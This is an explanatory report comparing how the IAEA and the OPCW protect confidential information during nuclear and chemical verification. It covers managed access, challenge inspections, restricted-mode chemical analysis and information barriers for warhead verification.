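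In 2014 the Department of Safeguards had its own network, separate from the rest of the agency's, and used encrypted laptops and memory sticks and a log of all activity. By 2025, according to the IAEA's report for that year, the department had a general-purpose network and a second environment, isolated from the internet, for information at the higher classification levels. Isolation makes a remote attack much harder but does little to stop an employee who already has access.

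Staff keep classified papers in safes inside secure offices, on floors with their own access controls. United Nations guards protect the whole building. In 2023 the department began to replace its access-control system and parts of its alarm and video-monitoring systems, and expected to finish in early 2026. It has also been developing backup systems at Seibersdorf in Austria and at a United Nations University site in Japan. The backups reduce the risk of losing information in an emergency, but they give the department more places to guard.

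### Audits and reports on the regime

The department's specialists, the Director General's internal oversight office and outside auditors all check information security. In May 1997 the Board asked the Director General to review and update the confidentiality regime periodically and to keep the Board informed. Rosenthal and colleagues list three later papers on the subject, from 1998, 1999 and 2002. The General Conference also covers the matter in its safeguards resolutions, and in 2020 it asked the Director General to keep reviewing the procedures for protecting classified information and to report periodically to the Board.

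The IAEA's public report of 2025, which responds to the General Conference's 2024 resolution, has five paragraphs on information security. They mention a rise in attempted cyber intrusions, a major project to detect them on the internet-facing network, staff training, and regular tests of whether the training works. The report doesn't give the number of confidential items, clearances or suspected breaches, all of which the OPCW's policy lists as items for its Director-General's annual report. The IAEA's Board may receive such figures in restricted papers, but the public report gives outsiders little basis for judging how well the regime works.

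### From an inspection to the Board

Article 10 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to tell the inspected state about each activity under the protocol within 60 days of carrying it out. If the activity concerned a question or inconsistency that the agency had raised, the agency must also give the state the results within 30 days of establishing them. The agency sends the state its conclusions once a year.

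The Board receives an annual Safeguards Implementation Report on all states. The edition for 2024 included the number and type of facilities under safeguards and the amount and cost of inspection work. The public receives only part of the report. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the Secretariat asked the Board to release the safeguards statement, the background to it and a summary. The Board released the same parts of the 2024 edition in June 2025.

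When the IAEA Board has doubts about a country, it can ask the Director General for a separate report. The Board requested one on Iran in its resolution of 20 November 2025, for its next regular session. The Director General addressed the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026), to the Board and, in parallel, to the UN Security Council. The Board asked for another in its resolution of 10 June 2026.

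These reports reach governments beyond the 35 on the Board. The Secretariat distributes them through GovAtom, a restricted website for member states. In 2014, GovAtom ran on the agency's general network, not the Department of Safeguards' own. According to Iran's 2021 note, more than 1,000 people from all the member states had access, including some who had left their countries' missions. Iran wanted the agency to limit access to Board members.

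Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 gives some support to Iran's position, because it mentions only the Board and agency staff as recipients of specific information about a state. However, the agency has had a stronger case for telling every member state about Iran's violations since June 2025, when the Board made a finding of non-compliance that the Statute required the Board to report to all members. The Statute does not specify how much technical detail the agency should include.

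### What the agency may publish

Paragraph 5, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), is stricter about publication, requiring a Board decision and the consent of the states directly concerned even for a summary. According to Iran, a technical supplement to its agreement allows such a summary to list the facilities that hold nuclear material and to give the types and amounts of the material in "effective kilograms", a unit that adjusts the weight of uranium for its enrichment. Iran complained in 2021 that the Director General's reports gave quantities in grams, along with details of how plants were built and operated. The Board had released such reports without Iran's consent.

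The case for detailed reports is that the Board needs specific information, which paragraph 5 allows the agency to provide. In November 2025 the Board demanded "precise information" about Iran's nuclear material. Its members could hardly judge whether Iran had complied if the Director General told them only that his doubts remained. If he also reported the size of a stockpile and when inspectors last measured it, they could assess the problem themselves and question his conclusions.

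This argument justifies giving detail to the Board, but it is a weaker case for publishing that detail. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has argued for more openness. FDD (2017) said the agency must protect confidential information but should be transparent enough for others to follow how it carries out its duties and uses their money. Figures on inspections and spending would largely meet that need without revealing a state's stocks. Publishing the stocks would also let independent experts check the agency's reasoning, but paragraph 5 allows this only if the state consents.

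An inspected state can publish its side of a dispute. The agency circulated Iran's 2021 note as a public document at Iran's request. In September 2026, Iran's ambassador referred the Board to a similar note with Iran's comments on the latest report (Najafi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*).

### The two agencies compared

The OPCW has a standing Confidentiality Commission to consider disputes. In 2021 Iran asked the IAEA to consider setting up a similar body.

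The IAEA's rules on compensation are more favourable to states than the CWC's annex, at least on paper. In 1996 the IAEA Secretariat told negotiators that paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 would apply if the agency breached its obligations, so the matter would be settled under international law. A state would still have to show that the leak came from the agency rather than from a government that had received the report.

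| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General duties in the Statute and safeguards agreements; Article 15 of the Additional Protocol; Board papers and internal rules | Treaty articles, the Confidentiality Annex and a policy adopted by the member states |
| Who classifies | A state may request classification, according to Iran; the full rules are not public | The state, for information it supplies; the Director-General or his delegate, for documents by staff |
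| Who receives reports | The Board, other members through GovAtom and sometimes the Security Council | All states parties receive declarations and general reports on verification; other information needs specific grounds |
| Independent body for disputes | No standing confidentiality commission | Confidentiality Commission |
| Claims after a leak | International law applies, under paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 | The annex excludes liability for breaches by staff |
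| What is public about the rules | Treaty texts, general descriptions and quotations from the 1997 papers | The annex and the policy in full |

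## Managed access: limiting what inspectors see at a site

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree on limits to what the team may see, record or sample, so that some secrets never reach the agency. Both agencies' rules on files, by contrast, protect only what inspectors have already learned. The CWC and the IAEA's Additional Protocol both provide for managed access, on condition that inspectors can still do their job.

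### What a host may cover at a chemical inspection

Part C of the Confidentiality Annex lets a host point out sensitive things and propose ways to protect them. The working rules are in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a host may protect sensitive installations and confidential data that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Paragraph 48 gives seven examples of what it may do:

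- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- cover sensitive pieces of equipment, such as computers or electronic systems;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, a technique the next section explains;
- ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms inside a sensitive building;
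- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The list is not exhaustive, and the host and the team negotiate how far each measure goes. But the host must provide access within the perimeter and must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take measures necessary for national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

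Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access to a place, an activity or information must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. Paragraph 49 applies the same duty to each building, container or vehicle that the inspectors could not fully examine. The host might let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, or lift part of a cover. If a laboratory keeps a missile guidance unit under a sheet, for instance, its staff could raise one side far enough to show that the object has no tank or pipework.

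The obligation is weak because it requires only "every reasonable effort". A host can try, fail to convince anyone and still claim to have met it. Part X doesn't appoint anyone to settle that dispute on the spot. Instead, the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to carry out their mandate, so a host that covers too much risks an unfavourable report.

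Negotiators had tried similar methods in treaties on larger weapons. According to Greco, the INF Treaty on American and Soviet missiles required the host to partly uncover, measure or weigh a covered object to show that it was not a banned item. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe let escorts refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres, though they had to declare whether it held equipment that the treaty limited. Size helps inspectors identify a tank or a missile, but a flask can hold a significant amount of a chemical agent, so chemical inspectors depend more on samples and records.

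Hosts also use managed access in routine inspections. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority, lists the areas that inspectors may visit at a Schedule 2 plant, including the feed lines and the outside of the reaction vessels. If inspectors ask to go elsewhere and the plant has no facility agreement, the manual tells escort officers to apply the managed-access rules of Part X. At plants in the lower-risk categories, access to records and to other parts of the site depends on mutual agreement. Any remaining ambiguity goes into the inspection report, and the Secretariat takes it up later with the National Authority.

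### Managed access at nuclear sites

Article 7 of the model Additional Protocol, which the NPT Briefing Book reproduces, requires the IAEA to arrange managed access when a state asks for it. A state may ask in order to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state may say in its declarations where it expects to ask for limits.

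Article 7 does not list techniques as paragraph 48 does, so the state and the agency have to work out the details. They can do this in a "Subsidiary Arrangement", a document that specifies how the protocol applies in that state. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis of the American protocol, the United States has one that names only some of the measures it intends to use. This is convenient for the host, but inspectors cannot plan for restrictions they learn about only when they arrive.

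A state's duty to offer other evidence depends on the type of location. Article 5 requires access to any place on a declared nuclear site and provides no substitute. At other places, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The same duty applies at locations the agency picks for environmental sampling, but there the state may also offer a neighbouring location. At these sampling locations, inspectors must begin with samples alone. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open, so they may never need to see the inside of an innocent building in any detail.

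The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a site for another visit, they can ask for access to any place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Such short notice is possible partly because the state has already supplied a map of the site and a description of each building. By contrast, a challenge inspection may go to a place the OPCW has no information about.

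### A challenge inspection hour by hour

A state that wants a challenge inspection must name the state it suspects and the provisions it thinks that state has broken, and give its evidence. It must also describe the site's size and type and name the airport or other point of entry. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour. He chooses the team, which may not include nationals of either state.

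The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop in Washington. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, so even a host with many allies on the Council needs them all to attend and vote against it.

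The remaining time limits run mostly from the moment the team lands.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The Director-General tells the host where the site is |
| Landing | The team informs the host of its mandate |
| By 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
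| By 36 hours | The host has brought the team to the perimeter |
| Up to 72 hours after reaching it | The two sides negotiate any disputed perimeter; if they fail, the host's version stands |
| By 108 hours after landing | The team enters the site |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | Preliminary report |
| Within 20 days of the end of the inspection | Draft final report to the host |
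| Within 30 days | Final report |

The 108 hours consist of 36 for transport and 72 for negotiation. The wait is much shorter at a chemical plant or weapons site that the state has declared. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours.

The perimeter is the first thing the two sides can argue about. The requested perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the requested area. The host can therefore keep inspectors further away for a time but cannot exclude a building from the inspection.

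During the negotiations, the team may work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, where it can take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples and point instruments inward. It also watches the exits and may search departing vehicles under managed access, but people leaving on foot or in private cars are exempt from inspection. A host can therefore send home an engineer with a folder of trade secrets. A violator could send out incriminating papers or a small vial in the same way, though moving a reactor or a stock of filled shells would be much harder.

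At the briefing, the host gives the inspectors a scale map and may identify what it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan naming the areas they want to enter. Once inside, they must begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and use more intrusive ones only as necessary. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The requesting state may also have an observer on the site, which weakens the protection gained by excluding its nationals from the team. The observer sees only what the host permits, but the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The observer may contact the requesting state's embassy at any time during those 84 hours, so the findings may reach that state the same day.

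The main report summarises the team's activities and factual findings in general terms. Details of the suspected violation go into an appendix that stays in the Secretariat. When the host receives the draft, it can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it doesn't want circulated. The Secretariat adopts the host's proposed changes "wherever possible", at its own discretion. The preliminary report offers the host less protection, because it goes promptly to the host, the accuser and the Executive Council, and Part X gives the host no similar chance to comment first.

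Tucker's workshop tested the timetable on a fictional country suspected of making nerve agent at a chemical complex. The United States delivers its request at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The Director-General notifies the host at 4.00 on Tuesday, and four inspectors land at 17.00. The other 26 have to take three later flights, and the host refuses to let anyone leave for the site until all 30 have arrived. The two sides agree on the perimeter on Wednesday evening, and the team reaches the site at 2.00 on Thursday, 33 hours after the first inspectors landed.

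The host then makes the inspectors wait until 5.00 on Sunday, 108 hours after the landing, although nobody disputes the perimeter any longer. This keeps to the outer limit but is hard to reconcile with the rule that access must begin "as soon as possible". By then the host has had just over five days since the notice to cover what it wants to protect, time it could also have used to remove evidence of a violation.

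### No requests, and what the exercises show

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for other missions, in Syria and elsewhere. In October 2025 the Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation itself but is ready to respond when asked (OPCW, 2025). Tucker suggested in 2002 that political considerations, the wish to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request would all influence whether states used challenge inspections.

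The evidence on how managed access works in challenge inspections therefore comes from exercises. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trials, some with OPCW representatives. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described Britain's experience at Tucker's workshop. In his view, a host that prepares the site carefully can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern, since this made inspectors more willing to believe them. He also advised them not to guess at answers. In some trials, however, hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspect that they were being led.

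Like the trials during the treaty negotiations, these trials tested hosts with nothing to hide. They also used teams of about ten inspectors, whereas the workshop's planners assumed that a large chemical complex would need 30. A bigger team can inspect more of the site in 84 hours, but the host needs more escorts to watch it, and one tired escort may be enough to reveal a secret.

The OPCW still trains inspectors for an inspection that may never happen. In April 2025, eighteen of them took a course in diplomatic negotiation that included role-play, which seems good preparation for a dispute over a covered machine. Governments have been slower to prepare. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 states parties had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had either not replied about visas or had sent incomplete information.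 An inspection requested in one of these states could lose much of its surprise before the team left.

### The arithmetic of choosing buildings at random

Random selection of buildings appeals to hosts because it keeps inspectors out of most of the site. Its value for verification depends on how many buildings hide a violation and how many the inspectors can enter.

Suppose that a site has N buildings, D of which hide something, and that inspectors choose n at random. There are C(N, n) possible choices, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n things from N. Of these, C(N−D, n) miss every building that matters. The chance of entering at least one building with a violation is therefore:

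P = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

With 40 buildings, the results are as follows.

| Buildings hiding a violation | Inspectors enter 8 | Inspectors enter 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 69% | 98% |

The method is good at detecting a programme spread over several buildings but poor at detecting one confined to a single workshop. To have a 90 per cent chance of entering that workshop, inspectors would have to visit 36 of the 40 buildings, which defeats the purpose of sampling. The method also protects a host's legitimate secrets. If the host keeps its most sensitive equipment in one building, inspectors who enter eight buildings have a 20 per cent chance of choosing it.

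Paragraph 48 refers to buildings of the inspectors' "choice", so they do not have to pick them at random. Good intelligence can therefore help them more than extra visits. If satellite images or perimeter samples narrowed the search to ten buildings, one of which hid the violation, visiting eight of the ten would give inspectors an 80 per cent chance of entering the right one.

Inspectors can enter the right building and still miss the violation, because the host may have covered the equipment or they may not recognise what they see. The host may also limit them to a random selection of the rooms inside. If they enter eight of 40 buildings and five of the 15 rooms in each, their chance of entering the one room that matters is 20 per cent multiplied by one-third, or about 7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nothing moves after they choose. The host could wheel a crate between buildings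 inside the perimeter even if inspectors are watching the exits, so inspectors should announce each choice as late as they can.

In Tucker's scenario, the host cites confidential government work and lets inspectors into only five randomly selected rooms of the 15 in a research laboratory. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The escorts refuse because it was not among the rooms selected. This misuses the rule, because a host that protects a room through random selection must still, under paragraph 49, make every reasonable effort to show that the room is unrelated to the suspected violation. A look through the door might have been enough. By the end of the scenario, the inspectors have had some access to every structure and detected no listed chemicals, but several ambiguities remain.

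### Documents that stay at the site

Documents pose a different problem from machines, because an inspector may need to read one in full and read it again the next year. Both paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 and the chemical rules let the state keep such a document on its own premises.

This protects the document from a burglary at headquarters, a hacked server or a dishonest clerk in another department, but inspectors can still remember what they read. An experienced centrifuge engineer might remember a rotor's important dimensions after one reading, so the arrangement works best for long, detailed material, such as a full set of drawings or several years of production records.

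The arrangement also hampers the agency, whose analysts in Vienna cannot compare a drawing they don't have with a procurement record or a satellite image. A new inspector has to travel to the plant to check a colleague's notes. The state could also replace a page between visits. Inspectors could guard against this by locking the file in a cabinet under the agency's seal, which would show whether anyone had opened it. The state could then add its own lock, so that neither side could read the file alone.

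These drawbacks are acceptable for most purposes because a plant's layout changes slowly and inspectors return regularly. They matter more in a challenge inspection, because the team has 84 hours, may never return, and cannot take a disputed record away to study unless the host agrees.

### Centrifuge halls and unannounced visits

IAEA inspectors needed to know that a gas centrifuge plant built to make reactor fuel was not producing weapons-grade uranium. But in the plant's "cascade halls", where pipes connect the centrifuges in series, they might also learn the machines' secret designs.

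INFCIRC/153 favours checks at "strategic points", places where inspectors can obtain the information necessary and sufficient for safeguards. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can weigh and measure the uranium as it enters and leaves without going into the halls where it is enriched, so operators had good arguments for keeping them out. But these measurements might miss a batch that the operator never declared, which gave the agency good reason to seek access to the halls.

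The Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled this between 1980 and 1983. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. They agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could demand entry to the cascade halls a limited number of times a year, and the operator had to admit them within two hours. They looked for unexpected equipment and signs of high enrichment, such as altered pipework, but did not examine the inside of the centrifuges. Paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 already allowed the agency to conduct part of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

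Critics can object that two hours is long enough to hide something, and that a short escorted visit will miss subtle changes. An operator can cover a control panel in two hours, but reconnecting a cascade and then restoring it takes much longer. The operator could instead feed enriched uranium through the same machines again, which leaves the pipes unchanged but requires extra containers and handling. Environmental sampling, which inspectors later introduced at enrichment plants, can also reveal high enrichment long afterwards. The participating countries accepted the arrangement, and it became the standard approach to commercial centrifuge plants. It does not help against a secret plant elsewhere, because inspectors cannot visit a plant they don't know exists.

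### Brazil's covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and put screens around the machines. It said it had to protect technology its own engineers had developed. The IAEA wanted to see more. Article 7 did not apply because Brazil had not accepted an Additional Protocol, so the two sides had to negotiate under the country's existing safeguards agreement.

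Inspectors visited in October, and the two sides reached an understanding the following month. Brazil kept the centrifuges screened, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves connecting them. The agency could also account for the uranium entering and leaving the plant. Enrichment at Resende began in 2006.

Some outside experts suspected that the screens hid not only Brazilian technology but also a resemblance to a foreign design, which would raise questions about where Brazil had obtained the design. Brazil could answer that safeguards exist to track nuclear material and that the agency has no mandate to determine where a design came from. Inspectors also find it harder to estimate a centrifuge's output when they cannot see the machine, and an operator who understated that output could have spare capacity for undeclared enrichment. But inspectors could still see the pipework, which they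 most needed to see because it shows how the machines are connected and whether someone has changed the arrangement.

That answer seems convincing for uranium that passes through the declared pipes. It is less convincing about capacity, which the agency had to judge from declarations and the plant's operating record instead of from the machines. The compromise also set a precedent that other centrifuge owners could cite, including those with less reassuring records.

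### Sampling at Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. It asked for access in early 2012, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed extensive work there, including changes to buildings and the removal of soil.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on terms in July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. The detailed arrangement for Parchin was confidential. That September, Iranian staff wiped surfaces in the building to collect samples, and the agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, visited the site. Amano acknowledged that Iranians had taken the samples but said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples' authenticity.

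The obvious objection was that the suspected state had collected the evidence against itself. A collector who chooses the wrong surface, or wipes it too lightly, can produce a clean result without tampering with the sample afterwards. The agency replied that it had controlled the procedure, and that a sample can be trusted if inspectors can confirm where it came from and that nobody has replaced it. If the agency chooses the surfaces and watches continuously, it makes little difference who does the wiping. Outsiders could not judge how closely the visit met that standard, because the terms were secret.

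The results did not especially favour Iran. The Director General's final assessment in December 2015 reported two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran said it had stored chemicals for explosives in the building, but the agency concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support this. It also said that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. The Board closed its consideration of the matter later that month.

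The delay probably harmed the inspection more than the choice of who took the samples, which critics focused on. Inspectors can supervise a swab and demand another if the first is unsatisfactory, but they cannot sample soil that has been removed. Iran kept the IAEA out of the building for more than three years, whereas the CWC limits the wait for entry in a challenge inspection to 108 hours after inspectors land.

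## Instruments that give an answer without showing the data

A host can cover a machine with a sheet, but it cannot cover part of a chemical sample. A sample that might reveal a nerve agent also contains the solvents, catalysts and by-products of a company's process. Nuclear warheads are an extreme case of this problem, because the radiation that shows a warhead is genuine also carries information about its design. Engineers have therefore built instruments that measure something secret and report only the agreed type of answer.

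### Chemical analysis in restricted mode

The OPCW's main analytical tool is the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. As Forman and Gregg describe in *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (2014), the machine injects about a microlitre of the sample into a column, where different chemicals travel at different speeds and so come out one after another. A spectrometer then breaks each chemical's molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Software identifies the chemical by comparing the resulting pattern with a database of known chemicals (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). In one of Forman and Gregg's examples, two nerve agents produced the same main fragments, but the software could tell them apart by small differences in the rest of the pattern.

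Without restrictions, an analyst could search large commercial libraries for every chemical in the sample and learn a good deal about the factory. In "restricted" mode, the software searches only the OPCW Central Analytical Database and shows only the chemicals it finds there. A company's secret catalyst still passes through the machine, but its name does not appear on the inspector's screen.

The software could hide the catalyst from the screen and still save the data. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) therefore requires instruments to suppress both the display and the recording of unrelated information. They must also be able to report only whether a listed chemical is present. The host must be able to check these features when the equipment enters the country, and any detachable part that could retain information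 must be removable.

Governments can also examine the equipment well before an inspection. A state that has not had the chance to do so may refuse to let inspectors use the equipment on its territory. When the OPCW (2026) bought additional equipment, it told members that it would wait 30 days before using it.

The instrument stays in the Secretariat's custody, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires that it be specially protected against unauthorised alteration. Traces of the sample can remain inside the instrument, so the host may worry about letting it leave the site. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, inspectors can clean it again, send it to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, or leave the affected parts behind. As a last resort, they can leave the whole instrument at the site.

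Some instruments in use in 2014 lacked this protection. Forman and Gregg list hand-held infrared and Raman devices, which identify chemicals by how they absorb or scatter light, and a smaller mobile chromatograph. All were faster or easier to use than the main machine, but none was set up for restricted mode. A host with trade secrets therefore has a reason to insist on the main machine, even though it is bulky and takes a long time to set up. A facility agreement can limit the use of the others.

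### What the database leaves out

The OPCW database contains data on more than 5,000 chemicals. According to the OPCW, its own laboratory and outside laboratories supply the data, experts check them, and the Executive Council approves each addition. The Council's approval gives governments a say in what a restricted instrument can recognise. The OPCW (2024) updated its procedure for evaluating new entries. A group of specialists does the evaluation, working closely with the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board.

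The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, but a restricted analysis can report only chemicals in the software's database. This gap may matter little at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, because inspectors take samples there to check for undeclared *listed* chemicals. But a plant that secretly made an entirely new agent could pass the test.

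Some listed chemicals may be missing too, because the lists include whole families of compounds. In 2019 the member states added several groups of nerve agents, including the Novichok type used in Salisbury the year before. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) found significant gaps in the available information on the new entries, which limited the work of the Secretariat and its laboratories. The board urged states to share what they had, but those with the best data may be reluctant because others could ask how they obtained it.

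The database can also include relevant unlisted chemicals, and specialists recommended some in a report by the OPCW (2018). The advisory board wants more added, including chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Each addition would make it harder to hide a weapon, but would also let inspectors see more at plants that use the chemical lawfully. A drug company, for example, might not want inspectors to learn which anaesthetic it is developing.

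Restricted mode also makes a false alarm harder to resolve. An impurity from an ordinary process can resemble a banned chemical, and the OPCW ranks this risk among the biggest challenges in its analysis. An analyst with the full data could look for other signs that the banned chemical was produced, but in restricted mode the host might have to choose between leaving a positive result unexplained and showing more of the data.

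### Splitting samples and sending them away

At a chemical plant, the company's staff normally take the sample while inspectors watch. Under the OPCW's standard procedure, the sample is then divided into eight portions. The inspected state receives one as a reference, which it can use to challenge a result it thinks is wrong. The team uses two for analysis on site, and the other five are kept in reserve.

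Under the convention, the inspection team analyses samples on site "where possible". If the team needs further analysis, the Director-General chooses at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW. The sampling kit contains bar-coded labels and tamper-indicating seals, so a laboratory can identify each container and see whether anyone has opened it.

Laboratories must pass regular tests to stay on the OPCW's list, and the OPCW does not publicly disclose which ones work on a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to pressure the analysts or steal their results.

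A host gives up much of its technical protection when a sample leaves the site. Designated laboratories have more powerful equipment and can identify chemicals that are not in the database. Their analysts could also examine the impurities, which may show how someone made a chemical and where it came from. The Scientific Advisory Board wants to develop this method, known as chemical profiling, because it could help trace the source of an attack. But a company's production method may be the secret it is trying to protect, and once the sample is in a laboratory, the company depends mainly on the secrecy agreements. Using two laboratories makes the result more reliable, but it also increases the risk of a leak.

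The IAEA protects its environmental samples in almost the opposite way. The laboratory may measure everything in the dust, but a code conceals which plant the dust came from. This works well for uranium particles, which reveal the level of enrichment but little about the design of the centrifuge. It would work less well for a sample from a chemical reactor, whose contents might identify the plant. The code protects the state only from the laboratory, since the agency has to match the result to the plant in order to use it.

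### A red or green light for a warhead

Neither agency inspects nuclear warheads. If two countries agreed to dismantle some, each would want proof that the objects going into the other's dismantling plant were real warheads. But the owner could not let inspectors see inside them. If the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also forbid the owner from helping that country build them.

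An information barrier is meant to prove something about an object without revealing secret data. A detector measures radiation from a closed container and sends the data to a processor in a sealed, shielded box. The processor calculates an agreed property and compares it with a threshold. A green light comes on if the object passes, and a red one if it doesn't. The device then erases the data.

Suppose the two sides want to check whether the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. They might set the threshold at one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, since weapons-grade material contains less plutonium-240 than that. The light would be green whether the true ratio was 0.05 or 0.09. But if inspectors could change the threshold and measure again, each answer could halve the possible range of the ratio. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original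 width, so the two sides have to fix the threshold in advance and limit the number of measurements.

This method checks "attributes", such as the type and mass of plutonium. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) notes that it has been the preferred method, partly because it can avoid the use of classified objects, but that it can miss some forms of cheating. For example, a host could put a suitable lump of plutonium in the container and keep the warhead. The alternative is to compare the object with a "template", the radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This comparison is harder to fool and can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

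### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on such equipment in September 1996, in what became known as the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments were considering placing plutonium and highly enriched uranium from their weapons programmes under IAEA verification. Some of the material was still in weapon parts, whose shape and composition were classified.

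The specialists settled on three attributes to check for plutonium: that it was present, that it was weapons-grade, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. They planned to count neutrons and measure gamma rays behind a barrier that would shut the system down if anyone opened it during a measurement. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a barrier working on a real weapon component. Russian specialists later built a system at Sarov, their main weapons laboratory, and demonstrated it to American visitors in 2009.

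The initiative had ended in 2002, after the participants had drafted a model agreement and done most of the technical groundwork, but neither government then placed classified material under IAEA verification. The demonstrations were good evidence that a barrier could take the measurements and hide the details, but they showed much less about how the IAEA could trust a machine that the inspected state had built, or had kept in its own weapons plant between visits.

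### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working on that problem in 2007. Their project was unusual because only Britain had nuclear weapons. The British therefore had to develop the equipment with Norwegians who could never learn the information it was meant to hide.

In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway with the roles reversed. Norwegians played the country dismantling a warhead, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the fissile material. The reversal let both teams speak freely, since the host had no real secrets to reveal. The two countries held another exercise in Britain in 2010.

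The partners also designed a simple information barrier together, using a commercial gamma-ray detector, separate electronics, and red and green lights. Early prototypes detected cobalt, and the partners later worked on a version for weapons-grade plutonium. Because engineers from both countries had worked on every part, each side could understand how the device should behave. But they still lacked a fully convincing way to show that a finished unit matched the drawings after the other side had handled it. The cobalt exercises also could not show whether inspectors would trust the device when it measured a real warhead.

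### Equipment that each side suspects

The host worries that the device contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors worry that it contains a hidden switch that lets the host turn the light green at will. Either side could reassure itself by building the device or being the last to handle it, but that would worry the other side.

The host usually has the stronger claim to handle the device last, because the host is responsible for safety near the warhead. Once the device has measured a secret, the host will also refuse to let it leave, so the inspectors cannot take apart the unit they most want to examine.

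The inspectors can instead ask for several identical units. Suppose the two sides build ten to a joint design and store them at the host's site. On the day of the inspection, the inspectors choose one at random to measure the warhead and take some of the others home to dismantle. If the host has altered five of the ten and the inspectors dismantle only one, there is a 28 per cent chance that they measure with an altered unit and dismantle a good one. If they dismantle all nine others, the host's best option is to alter a single unit, which has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen for the measurement. The host can protect itself in a similar way by dismantling some randomly chosen units before the inspection.

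The calculation assumes that an expert who takes a unit apart will find any alteration. That is a large assumption for a modern chip, which may contain billions of transistors. If one side had hidden the same flaw in every chip and the other could not recognise it, random choice would not help. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton therefore built a barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. It is easier to examine because it has only a few thousand transistors. Its designers also had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, although someone could still tamper with an old chip or substitute a copy.

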